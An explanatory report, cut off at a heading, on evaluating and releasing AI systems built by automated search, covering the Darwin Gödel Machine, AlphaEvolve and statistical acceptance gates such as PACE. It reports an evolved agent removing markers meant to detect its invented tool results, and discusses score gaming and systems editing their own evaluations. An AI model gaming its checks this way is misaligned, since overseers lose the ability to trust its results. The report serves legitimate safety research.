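# Staged deployment and pre-release evaluation of AI systems built by automated search

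## How automated search builds AI systems

In automated search, a program proposes many variants of an AI system, tests each one and keeps those that score well. Engineers still choose the starting point and usually write the tests, but they no longer write every change. The idea is decades old, but language models made it practical because they can write thousands of changes to an AI system's code. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, collected 1,250 papers from 2024 onwards on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and 74% of those papers dated from 2026.

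When AI systems are built by automated search, people use the same tests to guide the search and to decide whether the result is fit for use. Human engineers also tailor systems to tests, but a search can do so hundreds of times in a night. Much of the disagreement over how to test and release these systems comes from this double use.

### One turn of the search loop

The search loop repeatedly proposes variants, tests them and keeps some. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes one such loop in detail. The loop searches for a better rule for removing entries from the KV cache, where a language model stores intermediate results about the text it has read so far.

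Each turn, the loop draws one program as a parent from the archive, the stored collection of earlier variants. It then builds a prompt containing the full parent and three to five other programs from the archive, chosen for high scores or for being unlike the rest. The proposer, here a language model, returns a list of edits. The loop applies them to produce a candidate, a variant that has not yet passed any test. Testing starts with a syntax check, which takes little compute, and ends with a measured quality score. The archive has a separate cell for each kind of program. If the cell for a surviving candidate's kind is empty, the loop stores the candidate there. Otherwise, the candidate replaces the incumbent, the version currently in the cell, only if it scores strictly higher. In a run of 1,500 turns, about 12% of the proposals entered the archive.

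The search can work even if most proposed edits are bad and the proposer can't explain why the good ones help, but it depends entirely on the tests to reject the bad ones.

### What the search can change

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one step of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\ \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

where $X^{(k)}$ is the part under change at version $k$, $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback on how it performed, and $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The improver carries a version number too, since it may also change from one round to the next.

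The easiest thing to change is a prompt, the written instruction a model receives. Many searches rewrite the whole scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that turn a language model into an agent. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), a "meta agent" reads an archive of earlier agents, describes a new design and writes it as a short program. It reviews the design twice for novelty and can try up to five times to refine it. The finished agent is then added to the archive with its score. The underlying language model stays the same.

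A search can also change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. *SIA* (2026) edits the scaffold until the gains level off and then updates the weights. Other systems change the training environment. POET, an example in the survey by Liu and colleagues, mutates environments, trains an agent in each and moves agents between them.

Finally, the search procedure can be open to change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine the agent that solves tasks and the agent that edits it into one program, and the system can rewrite any part of that program. An editing procedure that had evolved on paper review and robotics tasks still helped when they applied it to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. However, their main experiments kept the language model, the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents fixed, and they do not present the results as evidence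 of self-accelerating progress, the strong form of recursive self-improvement. In recursive self-improvement, an improved AI system is better at making the next improvement. A search loop can produce increasingly capable coding agents without getting better at improving them.

Gains have come at several of these layers. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Changes to an agent's memory raised one system's score from 68.4% to 77.8%, and new tools raised another's from 70.6% to 75.4%. These figures don't rank the methods, because the systems differ in too many other ways. For a tester, the layers differ more in the kind of change they produce. Anyone can read and undo a scaffold edit, but a weight update leaves only numbers, and a change to the search procedure affects every later candidate.

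### Evolution, opponents and self-modification

Evolutionary search keeps a population of variants and generates new ones from the better ones. The best-known current example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main parts: a language model that mutates programs and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, that runs and scores each program. The search also keeps weaker and more unusual programs so that it can return to them and branch again. A search that always builds on its best program tends to get stuck at a point where every small edit makes the program worse. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), several systems of this type also divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately.

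AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models as its proposers, has also made Gemini faster to train. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the search found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made a core routine 23% faster and cut training time by 1%.

In adversarial search, a system and its opponents or test cases improve against each other. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one language model in two roles. In one role it plants a bug in a real codebase and weakens the existing tests so that they miss it. In the other it has to repair the bug, with the removed tests as its only description of what is wrong. The bug-planter's reward depends on $s$, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

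$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails basic consistency checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The planter earns 0.82 for a bug that one repair attempt in ten fixes, but only 0.1 for a bug that half the attempts fix. It therefore does best with bugs that the repairer rarely fixes, and which bugs those are changes as the repairer learns. Failed repairs go back into the pool as new, messier bugs. With a plain prompt, the planted bugs shrank to superficial one-line edits, so the researchers told the model to delete larger pieces of code or revert past changes. The trained model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and beat a version that had learned from human-written bug descriptions.

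In self-modification, the agent being improved edits its own code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) tracks an agent as it repeatedly edits itself. On a subset of SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 17% of tasks at the start, still 17% after two rounds, 30% after five and 53% after fourteen. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it rose only from 65% to 67%. The agent also built a tool for navigating code, which may have helped partly because the benchmarks consisted mostly of Python. Such an improvement is real, but how far it carries over to other languages is unknown without testing.

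### From proof to measurement

The classic design for a self-modifying system had no benchmarks at all. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a machine that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known of its environment, and its utility:

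$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau)\ \middle|\ s, Env\right]$$

A Gödel machine's utility is the total reward $r$ it can expect between the present moment $t$ and the end of its life $T$, given its own state $s$ and the state of its environment. Its proof searcher goes through possible rewrites of the machine's code, each paired with a proof, until it proves that making a rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes the option of continuing to search and finding something better later, so the proof also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the resources available.

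Schmidhuber's machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some improvements cannot be proved even in principle, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Many more would take too long to prove. The first limit did not worry Schmidhuber, who remarked that where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". But engineers routinely adopt unproved changes after trying them out. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a proof is impossible in practice for a modern agent, since even an obviously useful new tool may confuse a model that learned to work with a different setup. Their system accepts benchmark results as evidence instead.

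Replacing proofs with test scores made self-modifying systems buildable but gave up a guarantee. A proof covers every case that its axioms describe, while a score covers only the tasks in the test. A loop that relies on scores can therefore make a false commit, which is an accepted change that does not improve true performance. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, concludes that a successor's better score is not in itself evidence that it will do better in deployment, and that claiming it will requires a separate argument about selection errors and the gap between test and use.

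### Gates and stages

It helps to distinguish the acceptance gate from the release gate. The acceptance gate is the rule inside the search loop that determines whether a candidate stays. The release gate is the decision about whether a system may move to its next stage of use.

A company that sells a coding agent might run a search loop that proposes 200 edits to the agent's scaffold every night. The loop's acceptance gate keeps a candidate if it fixes more bugs than the incumbent on a set of 300, and no person looks at the individual edits. On Monday the company's programmers start using the latest incumbent, which also proposes the edits on the following nights. Both uses are internal deployment, the use of a system by its developer's own staff or research pipeline before any public release. The second use is easy to overlook because an agent that rewrites itself can enter internal deployment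 as soon as it passes the acceptance gate, without anyone deciding that it should.

Before customers get the agent, the company runs a pre-release evaluation of its capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Testers give the agent bugs that were not used in the search, try to make it leak passwords, and check whether it could break into a server. At the release gate, someone with the authority to block the release reviews the results. If they approve it, the company may still choose staged deployment, which means releasing the agent to successively larger or less restricted groups of users, with a decision between stages. Fifty volunteers might use it first, approving each of its edits by hand, followed by a tenth of all customers and then everyone. AlphaEvolve was released in a similar way, with a private preview on Google Cloud announced in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and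 general availability in July 2026.

The imagined company's search loop keeps running during the rollout. By the time a tenth of the customers have the agent, the loop may have produced a dozen newer incumbents with higher scores, none of which has gone through the evaluation.

Most published research assumes a similar division of labour. Humans are "on the loop", in Chen and colleagues' terms, meaning that the improvement signal is automatic while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. Loops that validate and apply their own changes without human review are still rare in the papers they surveyed, though they note that outsiders can see what happens inside the leading companies only through what those companies publish.

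Staged release predates these systems. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but released only a much smaller version because it feared misuse of the full one. Over nine months, the company published four sizes in ascending order and studied the effects between releases. When it released the largest, OpenAI reported that readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats this as an early case of staged release and also discusses the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version. The largest GPT-2 model existed before the first stage began and stayed the same through the last, an advantage that is lost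 when a search loop builds the system.

This report covers five views on how to test and release AI systems built by automated search. One is that search can proceed with benchmarks, sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and human oversight. Three others are that each change should pass a stricter acceptance test, that evaluation should continue for as long as the system evolves, and that humans should approve every new generation. The fifth is the approach of frontier developers, who train the most capable models and base their release requirements on a system's capabilities. These views differ on whether search makes the tests of its results unreliable, whether the developers' frameworks cover systems built by search, and what a staged release can show about a system that keeps changing.

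## The view that search can proceed with benchmarks, sandboxes and human oversight

Researchers who build self-improving agents say, mostly in the safety sections of their papers, that search loops can run responsibly today if benchmarks judge the candidates, sandboxes contain them and people can inspect every change. They expect such searches to speed up scientific progress and perhaps make AI safer, since a search could also select for agents that are easier to understand. They don't claim that these precautions are enough to justify releasing what the search finds.

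The best-known experiment of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys 31 works on scaffolds and self-improving agents, describes it as the first practical Gödel machine built on a language model. The machine's agents were never deployed outside the laboratory, while programs found by AlphaEvolve run in Google's data centres.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

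The search starts with one simple coding agent, which Zhang and colleagues built from a language model with fixed weights and a small Python program. The program gives the model one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The search can edit the program, including its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the model, the rule for choosing parents or the way the archive works.

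Each turn begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of the benchmark tasks and already has $n_i$ working children, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has rarely built on. An agent that solves half the tasks but has nine working children has a weight of 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves only a fifth of them. Every agent with a less than perfect score keeps some chance.

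A second language model, OpenAI's o1, then analyzes a task that the parent failed. Its prompt contains the parent's code, the log of the failed attempt, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It proposes one general improvement, written as a feature request. The parent implements the request in a copy of its own code, which becomes the new candidate. Because o1 has the private tests in its prompt, it could suggest hard-coding the answers. The researchers checked the logs and edits for this and found no sign of it.

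The candidate first attempts 10 benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a candidate that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.

The archive stores every candidate that runs and can still edit a codebase. About half of the candidates in the SWE-bench run met this standard. The acceptance gate is very loose, and a low score only reduces an agent's chance of becoming a parent. Zhang and colleagues have a good reason to keep weak agents, because the line that led to their best SWE-bench agent twice passed through a version that scored worse than its parent. A gate that required improvement at every step would have ended that line. But a search can keep weak agents to branch from and still apply a much stricter rule, such as a statistical test, to the version that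 people use.

### What the search gained

In 80 turns, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful edits were ones a good engineer might make. The agent began to replace specific lines instead of overwriting whole files. It also began to make several attempts at each task, have a model pick the best, and take its earlier attempts into account.

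The researchers also ran versions with parts of the design removed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the system hardly improved. Self-improvement mattered less. When the initial agent made all the edits, the search still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its gain there was not due to chance.

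However, scores on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search overstated the agent's improvement, which was 24 points on those tasks but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. A held-out test gives a cleaner measure because the search never uses its items or scores. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test by evaluating each evolved agent on the benchmark that had not guided its search. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the initial agent's score, while the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

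The researchers then put other language models into the finished agents. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, the evolved scaffold raised o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%, although the search on SWE-bench had used neither model. On Polyglot, a similar swap to two Claude models gained little more than a percentage point each. The researchers take both results as evidence that the improvements are general. The SWE-bench results support this claim well, but the Polyglot gains are too small to add much.

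### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found it weak. Some high-scoring agents produced poor descendants, while some mediocre ones started lineages that kept improving.

They therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Ideally, the search would know each agent's clade-metaproductivity:

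$$\mathrm{CMP}(\mathcal{T}, a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the current tree of agents, $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the tree when the search ends, $C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ in that final tree, and $U$ is the share of tasks an agent solves. The formula gives the expected score of the best agent that the line will ever contain. Nobody can know this halfway through a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade so far:

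$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{tests passed in the clade} + \text{tests failed in the clade}}$$

Suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests but its descendants pass only 9 of 50, while agent B passes 3 of 10 and its descendants pass 27 of 50. A search guided by each agent's own score would build on A. Pooling each agent's results with its descendants' gives 25% for A and 50% for B, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. For each agent, it draws a random value from a distribution based on the pooled results, which is wider when there have been fewer tests. It then edits the agent with the highest value, which isn't always the one with the highest pooled rate. It also tests agents one task at a time, so a hopeless candidate doesn't use up a full round of tests.

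To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues compared the prediction for each agent in finished search trees with the best score that any of its descendants reached. They left the branch with the best descendant out of the pooled estimate, so that the estimate could not include the score it was meant to predict. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure, 0.444 for that of an earlier self-improving coding agent, and 0.778 for the pooled estimate. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.383, 0.274 and 0.626, respectively. Even a correlation of 0.444 means that an agent's own score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score.

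The better guide reduced the search's computing time more clearly than it improved the resulting agents. The search used 517 hours of processor time, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. After 800 task attempts, its best agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.7%), against 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine. In a longer run, the researchers evolved an agent on all of SWE-bench Verified and then tested it on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used. It solved 40.1% of them, up from 34.8% for the initial agent.

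For release decisions, these correlations mean that a benchmark score describes the current agent but gives only weak information about what the search will turn it into. The correlations concern only coding ability. The experiment did not test whether an agent that behaves well tends to have descendants that behave well.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to the true clade-metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that only the final agent matters. The last assumption suits a laboratory experiment, but if a company's staff use each new incumbent, any damage done by an intermediate version matters too.

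### Opening up the improving procedure

Later systems let the search change more. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that an agent called Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while it works on a task, so search and use are no longer separate. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the work on self-improving coding agents.

*Hyperagents* goes furthest in letting a system change the procedure that improves it. The Darwin Gödel Machine turns a failure into a feature request through a fixed step designed for coding. Zhang and colleagues made this step part of the program that the system can rewrite. The change made little difference on coding tasks but a large one elsewhere. In predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0 and the new system 0.71. A version that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand scored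 0.59, not significantly different from 0.71. Part of the rise from zero came from learning to answer in the required format.

In the experiment on grading mathematics, the researchers froze the evolved editing procedure and let it work for 50 turns. It produced a grader that scored 0.63, while the initial procedure typically produced nothing that worked. Transferring the editing procedure alone gave almost the full benefit. During earlier runs, the system had written itself a tool for tracking scores and a memory of what previous versions had got wrong. When everything stayed editable for 200 turns, a system that inherited these reached 0.64 and a fresh one reached 0.61, but the difference was not significant. The inherited procedure helped early in the search, but there is no good evidence that it raised the final score.

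The researchers kept the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents fixed, partly for safety. They also report preliminary results from letting the system change how it chooses parents. They see letting it change the evaluation too as a promising next step, although this would remove one of their current precautions.

### The precautions

Zhang and colleagues ran all the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in isolated sandboxes with limited network access and no way to alter the host computer. Time limits stopped runaway processes. The agents could change their own Python code, but only to raise their scores on coding benchmarks. An archive recorded every change with its test results, so the researchers could trace a fault to its origin and return to an earlier version. They monitored scores and code changes and did not use any of the agents for real software development.

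"Human oversight" here means watching the search and reviewing its record. Nobody approved individual changes, and the researchers state that the system evaluates its modifications without human intervention. Sakana AI, which built the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the record exposed an agent that had removed the markers used to detect invented tool results.

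The later experiments took similar precautions. Wang and colleagues used a full sandbox because a self-rewriting agent "may eventually change in unexpected ways". For *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues also hid the final test tasks from the agents and published logs of all prompts, tool calls and edits. They acknowledge that hiding the final tasks doesn't stop a system from gaming the scores it can see.

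Some of the same researchers propose building safety into the search itself, either by including it in the score or by adding a part that the system cannot modify and that can halt the rest of the system. They suggest these measures for future work, and the experiments did not depend on them.

### What Google checked before using AlphaEvolve's programs

AlphaEvolve's users mark the blocks of code that the search may change, and everything outside the markers stays as it was. One such block was a formula used by Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a job needs a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, the formula that AlphaEvolve found gives that machine the score

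$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Borg gives priority to the machine with the highest score. An engineer can see from the formula that the score is higher when a machine has plenty of room and when its processor and memory are used in equal proportion, so that neither runs out while the other sits idle.

Google DeepMind guided this search with a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested the result on recent workloads that the search had not seen. The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to an unsuitable machine. Google then rolled the formula out to all its data centres, where measurements confirmed the simulator's results. The formula recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. The published account mentions no smaller stage between the test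 on unseen data and the full rollout.

Google chose checks to suit each product that AlphaEvolve worked on. To speed up the matrix multiplication used to train Gemini, engineers ran the search on half of the matrix shapes they had collected and held back the rest for testing. The search could change how the multiplication was divided up but not the arithmetic. AlphaEvolve also removed some bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still functioned correctly. In part of the code that runs a large language model, AlphaEvolve achieved a 32% speedup. Automatic checks compared each version of that code with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

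People also put a great deal of work into the tests that guide AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that, in mathematics, experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints before the search reliably led to valid solutions. By May 2026, Google DeepMind was calling AlphaEvolve a core component of its infrastructure and reported that it had cut excess writes to storage in the Spanner database by 20%. The announcement does not describe the checks behind these gains.

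AlphaEvolve is good evidence that a company can safely use some products of automated search. The programs it produced were small and had narrow jobs, engineers could state what a correct result was, and the programs did not change after they were checked. A coding agent that writes software for strangers has no comparable definition of correctness, and its search loop may keep running after the agent is checked.

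### From safe experiments to release

The case for these methods rests on readable code, a recorded lineage, a fixed language model and contained runs. Together these are convincing evidence that the published experiments were safe, but each is weaker evidence that a system is safe to release.

A person can read 80 edits in two weeks but not 200 every night. Reading an edit to an agent also reveals less than reading Borg's formula because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the edit's effect depends on the language model that uses the edited code. Researchers can use the recorded lineage to restore an earlier agent, but this doesn't undo actions the newer one has already taken, such as sending an email.

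Keeping the model fixed makes the search easier to contain, since no candidate can have new weights, but the capabilities of the whole system can still change. The evolved scaffold tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench without changing the model, so an evaluation of that model in the simple scaffold would have missed most of its ability on those tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the safety of their work partly to the limits of the models of the time, and their search used a Claude model from 2024. They are confident that their experiments were safe but warn that "scaled up versions of it could be" unsafe.

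Containment is the precaution that release most directly removes. An agent can't leak a password in a sandbox with no passwords, customer files or open internet connection, even if it would leak one given the chance. Its clean record there is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave once customers give it access to all three. A release criterion has to name the behaviour that would block the next stage and require a test in which that behaviour could occur. The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmarks were not meant to serve as such a criterion. Its designers call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient" indicators of progress and discourage running its agents outside a sandbox.

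## The view that each change must pass a stricter acceptance test

Some researchers think the acceptance gate is the weakest part of a search loop. Many loops keep a candidate if it scores higher than the incumbent on a small set of test items, and they may apply this rule to the same items hundreds of times. Such a loop will accept many useless or harmful changes by luck alone. These researchers would let the search continue but want stronger evidence before a system adopts a change. Their proposals, mostly from the second half of 2026, range from a statistical test of about ten lines of code to a suite of 563 checks.

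The stricter test applies only to the version that becomes the incumbent. It matters most where the incumbent goes straight into use, as at the imagined company that sells a coding agent.

### Why a higher score is weak evidence

Suppose an agent answers 40 test questions, and an edit to its prompt changes the result on ten of them. If the edit is useless, each of the ten changes is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The score still rises if at least six are gains, which happens 38% of the time. A loop that tried 200 such edits on fresh questions would accept about 75 of them as improvements.

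Statisticians call this problem multiple testing, and they normally demand stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares a search loop to a scientist who tests many hypotheses on one data set and believes every positive result. A loop that follows this "greedy" rule keeps making false commits even when no real improvement is available.

Counting the tests and correcting for their number is not enough, because the candidates also depend on earlier results. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, point out that standard corrections assume that someone chose the candidates without looking at the test items. In a search loop, the proposer builds on whichever edits did well on those items, and it often reads the failures too. After a hundred rounds it may have written a prompt that suits these 40 questions and few others.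 (Picking the best of several candidates within a round inflates the score further.)

The obvious remedies require many more test questions. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the error of a 40-question test takes 160 questions. Using fresh questions in every round would solve the problem, but few loops have a steady supply of tasks with known answers.

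### How the PACE gate works

PACE tests the candidate and the incumbent on the same questions, so a run of easy questions can't favour either. It ignores every question that both get right or both get wrong. Each remaining question counts as a win for the candidate ($w = 1$) if only the candidate gets it right, or a loss ($w = 0$) if only the incumbent does.

The gate then treats the comparison as a betting game. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of $E = 1$ and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the candidate each time. After every win or loss, the wealth becomes

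$$E \leftarrow E\,\bigl(1 + \lambda(2w - 1)\bigr)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as $E \geq 1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated probability of accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. If the questions run out first, PACE rejects the candidate.

To see why this works, let $p$ be the candidate's chance of winning a question on which the two differ. For a useless candidate, $p$ is at most one half, so the gambler's expected wealth after the next question is

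$$\mathbb{E}[E_{i+1} \mid E_i] = E_i\,\bigl(1 + \lambda(2p - 1)\bigr) \leq E_i$$

The gambler can't expect to make money on a useless candidate, whatever the moment of stopping. Suppose the gambler walks away on reaching $1/\alpha$. The expected final wealth is still at most 1, and wealth is never negative, so the probability of reaching $1/\alpha$, multiplied by $1/\alpha$, can't exceed 1. Therefore

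$$\Pr\left[E \text{ ever reaches } 1/\alpha\right] \leq \alpha$$

This is Ville's inequality. It allows the gate to check the result after every question and stop early. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone checks after each question and stops when the result looks good.

At $\alpha = 0.05$ the threshold is 20. Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so eight are enough. If the candidate loses one question, it needs ten wins, because nine would leave the wealth at 19.2.

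In the earlier example of ten changed results, a useless edit now passes only if the first eight are all wins. The chance of that is 1 in 256, or 0.4%, compared with 38% under the greedy rule. But a strict gate on a tiny test set also rejects most moderate improvements. An edit with an 80% chance of winning each of the ten questions would raise the score by 15 percentage points on average. The greedy rule would accept it 97% of the time and PACE only 17% of the time.

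### One candidate or a whole run

The bound applies to each candidate separately, so if the imagined company's loop tests 200 useless edits in a night at $\alpha = 0.05$, the expected number of false commits could be as high as ten. The actual number could be far lower, as the 1-in-256 example suggests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Even the bound for a single candidate depends on conditions that search loops often break. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that it holds for one fixed candidate tested on fresh items. It no longer holds if the loop picks the best of several candidates before the test or reuses the same items across rounds. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover the whole loop and relies on experiments there. ZayxShawn also tried a correction across rounds but found it too cautious. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the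 correction missed the only real improvement in the experiment.

Other researchers have tried to bound the errors of the whole run. Eight months before PACE, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, proposed replacing the proofs of Schmidhuber's machine with statistical certificates that share one risk budget. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on their gate and gives the $k$-th test the error allowance

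$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{Z\,k\,\log^2(k+1)}$$

where $\delta_0$ is the budget for the run and $Z$ is a constant that keeps the total within it. Later edits therefore need stronger evidence. Sengupta describes it as an open question whether the guarantee survives when the system under test also produces the proposals and changes the conditions under which it is judged. The gate may also refuse every change indefinitely. In the live coding experiments, Sengupta left it out because it took too long to run.

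Sun and colleagues get a guarantee for the whole run by hiding the scores. Under their method, REUSE, the proposer learns only which candidate the gate promoted, if any. It can work freely with separate development data, but the test set can influence it only through this record of decisions. The possible records are countable, so REUSE divides its error budget among all of them. In round $t$, after $p$ promotions and with $K$ candidates per round, each candidate gets an error allowance of

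$$\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,K N}, \qquad N = K^p \binom{t-1}{p}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible records with $p$ promotions, and the extra factor $K$ accounts for the candidates in the current round. The factors in $t$ and $p$ spread the budget over an endless run. Then, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

The drawback is that the threshold rises steeply. With eight candidates per round and $\alpha = 0.05$, each candidate in the first round has an error allowance of 0.0016. In round 100, after three promotions, the allowance is about $4 \times 10^{-16}$, and a candidate would need more than 50 straight wins, which is impossible on a 40-question test.

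Sun and colleagues used a small language model to propose changes to a forest-cover classifier over 200 rounds. They ran this search 30 times with a test set of 2,000 items and 30 times with one of 10,000, comparing REUSE with gates modelled on those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve and PACE, among others. Up to 20.7% of promotions were false under the other gates, but none were under REUSE, and its final programs came within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. This is good evidence that a run-level guarantee is practical where test items are easy to obtain. Coding agents are a harder case, since the Darwin Gödel Machine tested even its most promising agents on only 200 tasks and its full run cost $22,000.

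### What the PACE experiments show

ZayxShawn tested PACE on agents built from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The search could edit only the prompt. It reused the same 40 test items in every round, and a separate set of 120 items that the gate did not use served as an audit. An accepted edit counted as false if it did not raise accuracy on the audit, and as harmful if it lowered accuracy.

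In the main experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt of an agent that solves school mathematics problems. Removing it was the one large improvement available. The results are averages over five runs:

| Model size and gate | Accepted edits per run | False | Harmful | Accuracy gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 ± 3 |
| 1.5 billion, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 ± 4 |
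| 3 billion, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 ± 30 |
| 3 billion, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 ± 4 |

PACE accepted the planted improvement every time and accepted nothing else. It used about 18% fewer test questions than the greedy rule because it could stop early. With the smaller model, final accuracy was the same under both rules. With the larger model, the greedy rule sometimes accepted a seriously damaging edit, which accounts for the 30-point spread.

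A second experiment had no planted improvement, and the agents' answers varied randomly from one attempt to the next. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these were false according to the audit. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the largest lost none even though every edit it received was false. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run, and accuracy barely changed.

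None of the five accepted edits was false, but with so few, the true false-commit share could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. The planted improvement was also very large, and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions found it just as reliably. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, worth 18 points, the greedy rule recovered all 18 and PACE only 14. The experiments support paired comparison with a high threshold, but they don't show that betting is the best way to make that comparison. They also used only one family of small models and one proposer. ZayxShawn describes the extension to agents that rewrite code as argued but not shown.

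### Whether fewer false commits make a better system

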